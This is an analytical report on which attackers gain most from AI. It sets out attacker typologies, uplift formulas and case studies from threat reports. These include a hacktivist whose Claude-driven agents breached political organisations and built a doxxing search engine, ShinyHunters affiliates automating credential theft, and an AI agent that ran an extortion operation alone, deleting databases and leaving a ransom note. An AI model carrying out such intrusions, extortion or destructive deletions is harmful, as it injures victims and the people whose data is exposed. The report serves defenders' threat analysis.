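# Which attackers gain most from AI: ideological, criminal and hybrid groups compared

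## Attacker types and what it means to gain from AI

Political hackers, extortion gangs, armed groups, governments and people acting alone now use AI models. *Uplift* is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. AI companies, governments and security researchers try to estimate uplift to help them decide which misuse to guard against first. For example, Google DeepMind set the cyber threshold in its September 2025 safety framework at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares this phrase with other companies' wording.

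How much AI helps an attacker depends on the attacker as much as on the model. The same chatbot may write a beginner's first working program and save a professional twenty minutes. Any comparison therefore has to start with who the attackers are and what they could already do without it.

### Ideological, criminal and hybrid attackers

An **ideological attacker** attacks mainly for a political, religious or social cause. GhostSec, active since at least 2015, began as a group of hacktivists, people who break into or disrupt computer systems for a political cause. It became known through campaigns in which hacktivists took down thousands of Islamic State websites and social media accounts, according to *From Ideology to Financial Gain* (2025), a study by the security company Rapid7 of groups that moved from ideology to financial gain.

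A **criminal attacker** is mainly after money. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes criminals who mailed paper ransom letters to executives while posing as BianLian, a ransomware group. Ransomware is software that locks victims' files until they pay.

A **hybrid attacker** combines or switches between three motives, which are a cause, profit and service to a state. The hacktivist group GhostSec became a hybrid attacker. In October 2023 it launched GhostLocker, a ransomware kit that other attackers could use for a fee. On 15 May 2024 it announced that it had raised enough money for its hacktivism and was returning to it. It left GhostLocker to a partner group called Stormous.

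An attacker's methods are a poor guide to its type. The hacktivist group Ikaruz Red Team also uses ransomware, but to cause disruption and make political statements, so Rapid7 does not count it among the groups that turned to crime. Motives can be hard to establish even when a group has clearly changed. Rapid7 found that two more groups, KillSec and FunkSec, had moved from protest to extortion, but could not say why.

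### The crime-terror continuum

Scholars of terrorism ran into this sorting problem well before the current AI models existed. They speak of a *crime-terror nexus*, meaning the ways in which terrorist and criminal groups cooperate, borrow each other's methods or merge. Makarenko (2004), in *The Crime-Terror Continuum*, linked its growth to the end of the Cold War: as states sponsored less terrorism, crime became a major source of income for terrorist groups. Tamara Makarenko's model is a line with organised crime at one end and terrorism at the other, and a single group can slide along it in either direction. A teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, UNODC's *Theoretical frameworks on the linkages between organized crime and terrorism* (2019), describes four relationships on that line:

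- **Alliance.** A criminal group and a terrorist group trade skills or services, such as money laundering, bomb-making or access to smuggling routes. The deal may happen once or last for years.
- **Operational motivations.** Each side brings the other's methods in-house. Terrorists take up crime to replace lost state funding, and criminals take up political activity to improve the conditions they work in.
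- **Convergence.** Tactics and motives mix until one organisation has the character of both. It may end up at the opposite end of the line from where it began.
- **Black hole.** A weak or failed state lets converged groups flourish and becomes their safe haven. In some cases a hybrid group takes over the state itself.

Colombia's FARC guerrillas went through most of these stages. *The Crime-Terror Continuum* (Makarenko, 2005), a doctoral thesis that develops the model, dates FARC's alliance with drug traffickers to 1982–1994, the growth of its own organised-crime arm to 1994–1999, and its convergence to the years after that. Makarenko also argues that a group that has come to care only about profit might keep its political rhetoric because it keeps the government focused on political problems rather than criminal investigation, and because it still attracts recruits.

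Other scholars distinguish borrowing a method from working together. Shelley and colleagues, whose 2005 model UNODC also summarises, hold that the first does not imply the second. Mullins and Wither, in *Terrorism and Organized Crime*, likewise list "appropriation" separately from "interaction". The distinction is useful for thinking about AI because a political group that once needed a criminal partner to write its malicious software might now get the code from a model, and so adopt a criminal method without working with criminals. A further criticism of this literature is that it concentrates on organised crime and neglects the petty offenders who join extremist cells.

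State-aligned hacktivists don't fit well on Makarenko's continuum, which runs only between crime and terrorism and is premised on the decline of state sponsorship. These groups serve a government's aims, with or without its money or direction. They are still hybrids, because they combine a cause with service to a state. Some are hacking teams posing as hacktivists, a practice ENISA calls *faketivism*. Its examples are Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which it associates with the Russian hacking group Sandworm, and CyberAv3ngers, which it links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. A volunteer and a professional team may post under the same name but have very different abilities, so AI would add very different amounts to each.

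### Motive, resources and skill

"Ideological", "criminal" and "hybrid" describe motive only. Two attackers with the same motive can be far apart in money and ability.

Motive determines which targets attackers choose and what they count as success. Defacing a ministry website is a success for a protest group but earns an extortion group no money. The groups in Rapid7's study changed targets when their aims changed. As hacktivists, they mainly attacked government bodies. Once they sold ransomware, they attacked organisations of any size, in many sectors and countries, that they could break into easily.

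Defenders often count attacks by motive. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the team that protects the EU's own institutions, attributes 38% of the year's recorded activity to espionage and "prepositioning" (gaining a foothold for later use) and 30% to cybercrime. Such figures give little idea of how capable the attackers are.

Money, people, time and infrastructure determine how often an attacker can fail and try again. A salaried team can keep working after a failed attempt that might end a volunteer's campaign. GhostSec says it moved into ransomware to pay for this kind of persistence.

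An attacker's skill determines their *baseline*, which is what they could do without AI, using ordinary tools, search engines and hired help. Rapid7 points out that leaked ransomware-building software and rented kits already let people with little technical skill run extortion attacks, so even an unskilled attacker's baseline is well above zero. When a model writes malicious code for such a person, the uplift is only the improvement on what they could have copied or rented.

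### The OC1 to OC5 scale

Researchers in this field usually rate attackers' ability on a five-level scale of *operational capacity*, or OC. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, devised the scale for a report on protecting AI models from theft, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions. Each level describes the most resources a single operation can draw on.

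| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacking; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Work of individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Attacks by major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders |
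| OC4 | 100, from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states |

The scale ranks capacity regardless of motive. It places terrorists in OC3 with extortion gangs and disgruntled employees because robust defence against any of them takes a comparable investment. It also rates individual operations rather than groups, so a careless mass attack counts as OC1 or OC2 even when a capable group carries it out.

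RAND acknowledges that it combines funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into one number. This is convenient for planning defences, but it hides differences that matter for estimating uplift. A rich group with few hackers and a poor group with excellent ones could be at the same level, and a model that writes code would probably help the rich group much more.

### Relative and absolute uplift

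The cleanest way to measure uplift is an experiment. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes uplift studies as controlled trials that compare a group with access to a frontier model to a group without it. The comparison group sets the baseline. Several of the biology trials reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gave the control group ordinary internet access, so they measured what AI adds beyond that.

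Nobody can run such a trial on real extortion gangs. Analysts instead estimate *expected harm*, the average harm per year that they would expect from a kind of attack:

**expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success**

Anterola and colleagues merge the first two factors into a single volume of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses all four in risk models for the organisation SaferAI. An analyst works out the formula once without AI and once with it, and can then compare the results in two ways. **Relative uplift** is harm with AI divided by harm without it. **Absolute uplift** is harm with AI minus harm without it.

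The two measures can rank the same attackers in different orders. The example below uses only invented numbers to compare one attacker of each kind, assuming that AI changes only the chance of success.

| Invented attacker | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly harm | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist | 10 | 1% → 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 → $50,000 | 10-fold | $45,000 |
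| Criminal crew | 40 | 10% → 20% | $1 million | $4 million → $8 million | 2-fold | $4 million |
| State-aligned team | 5 | 40% → 44% | $10 million | $20 million → $22 million | 1.1-fold | $2 million |

The hacktivist leads on relative uplift by a wide margin, and the criminal crew leads on absolute uplift. The state-aligned team gains a mere tenth, yet it adds about 44 times as much harm as the hacktivist does. A line of algebra shows why:

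**absolute uplift = harm without AI × (relative uplift − 1)**

Even if AI multiplies an attacker's harm many times, the total can still be small if the baseline was small. The crew's baseline harm is 800 times the hacktivist's, and no plausible difference in their relative uplift is large enough to offset that.

Beginners also have more room to improve. A chance of success cannot rise above 100%, so better odds alone could at most multiply the hacktivist's harm by 100, the crew's by ten and the team's by two and a half. To gain more than that from AI, a skilled attacker has to make more attempts or do more damage with each success. If AI also let the crew double its attempts to 80 a year, its expected harm would reach $16 million.

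The gap widens when an attack has several steps. Anterola and colleagues treat many attacks as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Modest help at every step therefore greatly multiplies the overall chance for an attacker who usually fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has five equally hard steps. The hacktivist's 1% overall chance then means about a 40% chance at each step, and raising that to about 63% brings the overall chance to 10%. The state-aligned team's 40% overall chance means about 83% at each step, and raising that to about 85% brings the overall chance to only 44%.

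Chan and colleagues reach a similar view about biological threats. They expect states and equally well-resourced groups to gain less in relative terms because their baselines are high, but warn that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when a group has specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. They base this judgement on how baselines work, not on measurements of any state programme. They recommend that evaluators report uplift separately for different groups of users, since uplift for novices is a poor predictor of uplift for experts.

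The example has one attacker in each row, but the number of attackers, the first factor in the formula, can change the comparison. Matching the one crew's absolute uplift would take 89 such hacktivists, which is a large number but perhaps not an implausible one if AI tools are cheap and a cause is popular. AI may also draw in people who would never have tried an attack without it. Their baseline harm is zero, so their relative uplift is undefined (it would mean dividing by zero), and only the absolute measure can include them.

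### What dollars leave out

Harm to victims is an imperfect measure of what an attacker gains. A company may lose far more to an extortion attack than the criminals collect, and a hacktivist may care only about headlines. Dollar figures also leave out some of the harm. Murray and colleagues count only economic harm, for simplicity, but note that cyberattacks can also cause psychological, reputational and physical harm, and even deaths.

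Mass death is the hardest of these to fit into an average. An invented group with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 100,000 people has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. If AI raised the chance to one in 100,000, the expected toll would rise tenfold to one death a year, which still looks trivial beside road accidents. In nearly every year nobody would die, and the record of past incidents would show nothing. Legislators in California and New York have avoided using a single unit for such risks. Anterola and colleagues report that both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

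Some attackers aim to cause fear, a harm that barely shows up in a count of financial losses. Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors*, a commentary from early 2024, describes how the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram hacked a government database for private information about spy agency staff, and how Mexican drug cartels used spyware to track journalists and nonprofit workers.

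Exposing people's politics is a similar harm. A stolen list of a party's members or donors might sell for little on a criminal market, but the people on it may face harassment or lose their jobs, and nobody can make the list secret again. The hacktivist at the bottom of the invented ranking could move to the top if the ranking were based on people exposed instead of dollars lost.

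## One hacktivist against European political parties, 2026

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, to attack European political parties, news media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The main source on the campaign is Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic labels the attacker GTG-50029 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group") and says this person worked alone.

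Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had breached at least 14 of them. From a platform for managing political campaigns, the attacker stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Across all the victims, the attacker stole an estimated 12 to 26 GB of databases. The stolen data included lists of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data and student applications, some of them from minors. The attacker then built a site where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

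Anthropic does not name the movement or, as Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, describe the hacktivist's specific motivations. Loupia (2026), in *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations*, and Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) both identify the targets as French far-right organisations. The search site's name, "fafsearch", fits this, since "faf" is French slang for a far-right activist. Anthropic mentions no ransom demand. The case for calling this attacker ideological therefore rests on the choice of targets and on what happened to the data.

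### What AI did and what the person did

The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the secret codes that give a program paid access to an AI model, so the attacker paid little or nothing for computing. The attacker used the keys to run *agent frameworks*, software that lets an AI model carry out many steps of a task with little human input. Anthropic says the attacker used publicly available ones, such as PentAGI.

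AI agents did much of the reconnaissance. They surveyed targets before and after each break-in, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. This work is slow and normally limits how many organisations a lone hacker can go after at once. Anthropic places the campaign among its most automated cases, in which agents worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days.

**Tool building** went faster too. The attacker used Claude to write and debug code that exploited a flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The flaw had not been publicly documented before, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. On another site, the attacker built a hidden backdoor on the spot and tampered with the backups, presumably so the backdoor would survive a clean-up. At a media outlet, the attacker profiled thousands of readers' browsers while looking for editorial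 staff's accounts. Anthropic does not say how much of each tool Claude wrote.

The attacker's most ambitious software was a search engine for **data processing**. Stolen databases come in different formats, and matching a person across them is tedious. The search engine standardized identity and phone numbers, cross-referenced the party data with earlier leaks from other sources, and ranked the results. It held tens of millions of rows, some from breaches of the justice system and some containing national health identifiers. It also had automated tests and a packaged installation, as a commercial product might. For **publishing**, the attacker put the search engine on the dark web and prepared a separate leak site with an encrypted archive for each victim.

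The hacktivist, rather than the AI, supplied the cause and the list of enemies. Anthropic notes that across its cases people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including which targets to attack and what to do with the results. A person also had to think of combining party records with old leaks, connect the agents to the tools, notice when a model's findings were wrong, and keep going for weeks without pay, though AI made that persistence easier.

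### How capable was the attacker already?

Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, but gives no figure for this campaign. It also does not say what the hacktivist had done before or could do without AI, so the baseline is uncertain.

The baseline appears to have been well above zero. The attacker had a custom program, written in Rust, for finding exposed API keys. That program had to exist before it could find any keys, so the attacker either knew how to write it or already had some other access to AI. Directing a group of agents and checking one model's work against another's also takes some understanding of software, though the attacker may have learned it along the way.

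*Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026), an investigation by the French news site L'Informé, reports that at least one other AI, a Chinese one, also helped collect and sort the personal data. If so, losing access to Claude alone might not have hindered the attacker much, and the uplift from Claude would be smaller than the uplift from AI in general. Paquette also leaves open whether the culprit was one hacker or a team. A team would weaken Anthropic's most striking claim, that one person did what used to take several.

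How much AI helped depends on how many of the 42 organisations the hacktivist would have broken into without it. If the answer is two, AI multiplied the number of victims by seven and added 12. If the answer is seven, AI only doubled the number and added seven. Two and seven are both invented figures, and there is too little published evidence to choose between them.

Other French breaches suggest that getting into poorly protected organisations doesn't take great skill:

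- In April 2026 a hacker broke into the agency that handles French passports and identity cards. The deputy Jocelyn Dessigny, in *Piratage de l'ANTS*, a written question to the interior minister, says that the hacker was 15 years old, used a basic flaw and reportedly took between 12 and 18 million lines of data.
- In October a hacker calling himself ChimeraZ claimed to have targeted the Communist Party, La France insoumise and Renaissance, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Un pirate revendique des fuites de données chez trois partis politiques français*.
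- In November the Rassemblement national confirmed the theft of members' data from a tool it uses to manage memberships. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Le Rassemblement national confirme une cyberattaque et une fuite de données d’adhérents*, writes that a hacker had already published a file said to hold more than 432,000 of the party's records.

These are a rough baseline at best, because the hackers involved may have used AI as well. Still, a lone attacker stealing a party's membership list would not have been remarkable in France in 2026. Breaking into 14 organisations in one campaign and building a working search engine from the stolen data is much more unusual. AI probably helped most with the search engine. A good programmer could have built it without AI, but an unpaid volunteer might never have found the time.

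### Is "advanced persistent threat" the right term?

Anthropic writes that AI is "turning low-level 'hacktivists' into advanced persistent threats". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded group, usually working for a state, that gets into chosen targets and stays there for a long time.

The attacker exploited an undocumented flaw, built tools for particular victims and prepared to survive a clean-up, all of which people associate with such groups. Hacktivists usually deface pages or knock sites offline. RAND's scale would put one broadly capable person working for several weeks at OC2. Anthropic argues that a year earlier a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators, which sounds more like OC3. Martin reports that David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, similarly thinks AI is giving formerly state-grade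 capabilities to people who could never have built them. Anthropic found malicious hacking on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus but none on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, so the hacktivist didn't need the best models.

The victims matter as much as the tools in judging this attacker. The hacktivist's known victims were mostly websites and suppliers of political organisations, and Anthropic does not report the attacker beating any defender who was actively looking for intruders. Anthropic also does not say how long the access to any victim lasted, so it is hard to judge whether the hacktivist was "persistent". The same threat report describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and defence bodies. Its operators had AI agents rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it.

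Anthropic says that the attacks in its report were familiar in kind and that none depended on an entirely novel technique. The WordPress flaw was new, but attackers have long exploited flaws in website software. The term fairly describes how many organisations one person reached and how much software that person produced, but it overstates what the case shows about skill against hard targets. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* goes further, summarising the report as saying that AI has "removed the skill advantage" of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. A hacktivist and a spy agency can both use agents to attack dozens of organisations, but the hacktivist may still be less able to get into a defence ministry.

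### Exposure instead of ransom

A criminal looking for income would probably have skipped most of the 42 targets. Think tanks and small political publications rarely have much money for a ransom, and membership lists probably sell for little. The theft was also modest in volume. The 15-year-old reportedly took about a hundred times as many lines from the identity-document agency as the hacktivist took records from the campaign platform.

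The hacktivist's records were more dangerous to each person in them because they linked names to political opinions. An extortion crew makes money from the threat of publication, so it has some reason to hold back stolen data while it negotiates. The hacktivist's goal was to publish, and the victims had nothing to offer in exchange for silence.

AI contributed to this harm mostly after the break-ins. Few people would download a large raw database and work out how to read it, but a search box lets an employer or an angry neighbour check a name in seconds, with no technical skill. The attacker could also combine the party data with earlier leaks to link a person's politics to other personal details. A company might have used the same code to tidy up its customer records, but here it was used for *doxxing*, which means publishing people's private information to expose them.

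Many of those affected were not political figures. According to Paquette, the hacker targeted members of a far-right party and a training institute, users of a discussion forum, and subscribers to the magazine *Frontières*. Rahmoune (2026) reports in *Fuites chez Frontières* that security flaws at the magazine put the data of tens of thousands of subscribers at risk. A subscription is weak evidence of someone's beliefs, since journalists and researchers read publications they disagree with. Automated matching can also confuse two people with the same name. Anyone wrongly listed could face the same harassment as a party official and would be less likely to expect it.

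### Forbidden Hyena and other hacktivists

Forbidden Hyena, a hacktivist group that attacks Russian organisations, got much less from AI. *Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, describes three small scripts found on a server that the group used to control its attacks. The scripts were for keeping access to a machine and installing other software. BI.ZONE concluded that AI had written them because they contained detailed comments, readable names and leftover debugging messages, and because nobody had tried to disguise the code, although attackers usually disguise their own tools.

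The scripts did simple jobs, and two of them only installed or launched existing programs. A competent attacker could have written or copied them without much trouble. The group's more serious tools were a previously unknown program for secretly controlling victims' computers and a modified strain of ransomware, and BI.ZONE does not attribute either to AI. If AI played no part in those tools, it saved Forbidden Hyena some work writing scripts but had little effect on the damage the group could do.

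The group also had a different aim, which was to encrypt victims' systems and demand a ransom. This makes it a hybrid attacker despite the hacktivist label. BI.ZONE sees this as part of a trend. The share of ideologically driven attacks in its data fell from 20% in the first half of 2025 to 12% in the second, while hacktivists increasingly added extortion.

Oleg Skulkin, who heads BI.ZONE's threat intelligence team, took the scripts as evidence that the AI tools available to attackers were "quite standard and primitive". Three scripts are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the French-speaking hacktivist was building far more elaborate software with commercially available models that same spring. The two attackers may have differed more in how much work they gave to AI than in which tools they could get.

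BI.ZONE also estimated that fewer than 1% of attacks on Russian companies in 2025 involved AI. In February 2026 ANSSI (2026), France's national cybersecurity agency, said it knew of no AI-assisted attack on French organisations or individuals. Both statements suggest that such attacks were still rare, but investigators on the victim's side can easily miss the use of AI. They see the code an attacker left behind, which contains little evidence of AI if the attacker deleted the comments or used a model only to plan or to sort stolen data. Anthropic can see the requests to its model, but it describes its published cases as the most notable ones rather than typical misuse, and Martin notes that the company gave no figures for the overall scale.

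Apart from the state-aligned pro-Russia collectives, few other hacktivists are publicly known to have used AI. One, who goes by Martha Root, built chatbots to use on far-right dating sites. According to the newsletter AI Human Story, Root explained the project in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, and then deleted the sites live on stage. The chatbots helped Root infiltrate the sites, but Root deleted them with an ordinary script. The sites' administrator has since said the dating site will return.

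Root chose to go public, but most hacktivists who use AI have no reason to explain how they use it. Agranovich warned that outsiders know about the cases in Anthropic's report only because the company investigated and published them, and that companies may stop sharing if nobody encourages or requires it. Even companies that share can see only how their own models are used. If Paquette is right about the Chinese AI, Anthropic could not see part of the French-speaking hacktivist's campaign.

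## Data-extortion crews and the market in stolen AI access

By the summer of 2025, a criminal was using an AI agent to do much of the work of an extortion gang. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a campaign that may have hit at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, and gave it written instructions on preferred methods. Claude then helped find weakly protected networks, break into them and copy their data.

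The attacker threatened to publish the data instead of using ransomware. Claude analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's own figures. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude also drew up fallback plans, such as selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing the people named in it. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

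The same report describes a ransomware seller who depended on AI to build the ransomware. Anthropic says people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. The seller probably gained more from AI than the customers did, since unskilled customers could already use leaked or rented kits.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large databases and threatening to leak them unless the victim pays. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes several clusters of suspected affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014. Each cluster had its own tools and routines, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation.

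The affiliates specialised. A French speaker who went by "frkoo", among other names, concentrated on finding ways into victims' systems. Ten rented cloud servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. A second source supplied stolen access to GitHub, where companies store their software. Working credentials went straight to a chat group, sorted into more than 100 types. Most of the confirmed breaches linked to frkoo began with these credentials. Frkoo also ran a shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the cardholders' addresses and a web address that imitated that of the French national police.

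Another affiliate attacked suppliers to reach their customers. After breaching one online software provider, the attackers extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied over 2,100 sets of access tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in, from more than 40 corporate tenants (companies' separate areas on a shared cloud service). This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

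A breach of a different supplier exposed data from thousands of customer organisations. The attacker used Claude to help understand the product's programming interfaces and build tools to export data in bulk. The attacker also claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two extorted companies through their bug-bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws.

Starting from one stolen developer token, the attackers gained full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At an enterprise software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Anthropic says that operators often set a general goal and let the AI examine the systems, write programs and keep trying until it was done. The operators may not have understood the systems they were robbing. A thief with a password to an obscure business product would once have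 had to spend time learning what it opened, which gave defenders a chance to notice the intrusion.

The crews were fast, but these figures do not show how much of their speed came from AI, because Anthropic gives no times for comparable break-ins without it. ShinyHunters also has methods that do not depend on a model's hacking skill. Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, says that data-theft groups of this kind rely heavily on phone calls that trick employees into giving them access. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes 12% of the cases Coveware handled in the second quarter of 2026 to ShinyHunters.

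The damage was still large. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of one technology provider's data, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They told an energy company that they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes, though Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

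### Turning access into money

A crew like this can make money from almost anything an AI agent finds. It can sell card numbers in a shop, trade passwords with other criminals and hold a customer database for ransom. More break-ins gave the affiliates more to sell through channels that already existed. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties had to build an outlet for the stolen data from scratch, and had no use for most of what a typical company stores.

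Criminals can also reinvest their earnings. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) traces the finances of Cl0p, a gang that buys an unpatched flaw in widely used business software and uses it to extort as many of the software's users as possible. The flaw used in the first such campaign, in 2021, reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that nearly a quarter of the victims paid and that Cl0p earned tens of millions. A gang with that income can buy skills that its members and their AI models lack.

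Cheaper labour also changes who is worth attacking. An attempt breaks even when the expected ransom covers its cost, which gives a minimum ransom:

**smallest worthwhile ransom = cost of an attempt ÷ (chance of breaking in × chance that the victim pays)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs a crew $5,000 in labour, that half of all attempts succeed and that one victim in five pays. The crew needs $50,000 from each payer to break even. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $500, it needs only $5,000, and a dental practice becomes a reasonable target. The break-even payment would return to $50,000 if the share of victims who pay fell to one in 50.

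Cheap, high-volume attacks were profitable without any known help from AI. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) gives the example of Akira, a ransomware group that used a software flaw to attack record numbers of mid-sized companies in July and August 2025. Akira generally demanded less than attackers demand from large companies, but an above-average share of its victims paid.

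There is little sign yet that AI has pushed extortion towards smaller victims. The median victim in Coveware's cases had 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026, 50% more than in the previous quarter. Very small businesses may be missing from these figures, however, since few would hire a specialist firm to deal with an extortionist.

AI may also let a crew demand more money. Arete (2026), another company that responds to attacks, found that groups appeared to be using AI more to search stolen data for items that would put pressure on the victim. Reading a terabyte of documents takes a person a long time, and a crew that skips it may never learn that it has files about a lawsuit or a secret merger plan.

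### Victims who refuse to pay

Most victims don't pay, and attackers cannot change that just by using a model to break into more companies. The table gives Coveware's figures for its own cases. The 2025 figures come from TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* and the latest from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

| Quarter | Victims who paid | Paid when data was only stolen | Average payment | Median payment |
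|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 19% | $376,941 | $140,000 |
| Q2 2026 | Record low | 15% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | Just over 20% | Slightly higher than in Q2 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

The averages fluctuate because a few law firms and other large victims paid heavily. Other negotiators also report that few victims pay. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that at the security company GuidePoint, the share of clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year. The lower figure represents about six of 29 clients, so the exact percentage means little.

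Estimates for the whole market exist only up to 2025. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis put that year's ransomware payments at $820 million, 8% less than in 2024, although the number of victims rose by half, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Income per victim therefore fell by about 39%. Chainalysis raised its first estimate for 2024 from $813 million to $892 million, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The 2025 total could plausibly rise to $900 million, which would reduce the fall in income per victim to about a third.

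Attacks kept increasing in 2026. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that extortion groups listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter, the most on record, according to a count by the security company Check Point. The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in a single quarter. This is consistent with AI making it cheaper to start a gang, but there are other possible causes, such as members of broken-up gangs starting new ones. The victim lists are also unreliable. One group published most of its victims in a single batch, apparently of old cases.

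If AI had made extortion much more lucrative by the end of 2025, total payments would probably have risen. AI may still have made extortion more harmful, because refusing to pay saves the victim money and denies the gang income but doesn't get the stolen customer records back or stop the gang from publishing them.

Victims have good reasons not to pay. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole many customers' records from Klue, a software supplier. Coveware writes that someone reportedly paid to have the data destroyed, and that a second criminal group then turned out to have samples of it. In the following quarter, a leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats exposed several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

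AI could make this problem worse for the criminals. If agents let more crews steal the same records, any one crew's promise of silence is worth less to the victim. This is especially likely with breaches like the one that exposed 200 customers at once, because they resemble Cl0p's campaigns. By the fifth of those campaigns, in late 2025, Coveware judged that the method was becoming less effective.

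Police action also limits these groups. In September 2026, Dutch authorities arrested a 24-year-old suspect linked to ShinyHunters, and Jordan reportedly detained a second alleged member. Spanish and German police dismantled KillSec, one of the groups that had moved from protest to extortion, and arrested three people, including a 16-year-old suspected operator. Criminals also attack each other. According to Pogorelec, ShinyHunters, or someone using its name, reportedly broke into Cl0p's website that September and demanded money and a public apology.

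AI does little to protect a gang from arrest. Someone still has to negotiate, receive cryptocurrency that analysts can trace, and convert it to spendable cash. Frkoo ran an elaborate automated search for passwords but left a server address and several of the operation's own access codes exposed.

### Criminals with less skill

AI can help a low-skilled hacker break into many systems if they are poorly secured. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing company, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The owners had left the firewalls' controls reachable from the internet behind weak passwords, so the attacker didn't need to exploit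 a flaw in the devices.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and sort the stolen settings. In several organisations the attacker then copied every user's login credentials and also targeted backup servers, a common step before ransomware. Amazon's researchers thought that so many tools would normally have suggested a well-funded development team.

Those tools were crude, and the attacker could not repair them when they failed. The attacker's notes, left on an unprotected server, record repeated failures against up-to-date systems. AWS rates this person or group as low to medium in skill, and observed that they passed over well-defended organisations for easier ones. AI had increased the number of targets they could attack far more than the difficulty of the attacks they could carry out.

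It is less certain that the attackers were financially motivated criminals. AWS suspects they were because the targeting was indiscriminate and the work unsophisticated, but it reports no ransom demand. Counting every unsophisticated attacker as a criminal would make AI appear to help mainly unsophisticated criminals.

AI did more of the work in a case from July 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes it as the first documented extortion operation that an AI model ran from beginning to end. Clark leads threat research at the security company Sysdig, which named the attacker JadePuffer. An AI agent broke into a server used for building AI applications, collected passwords and keys from it, and then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with entire databases, and left a ransom note.

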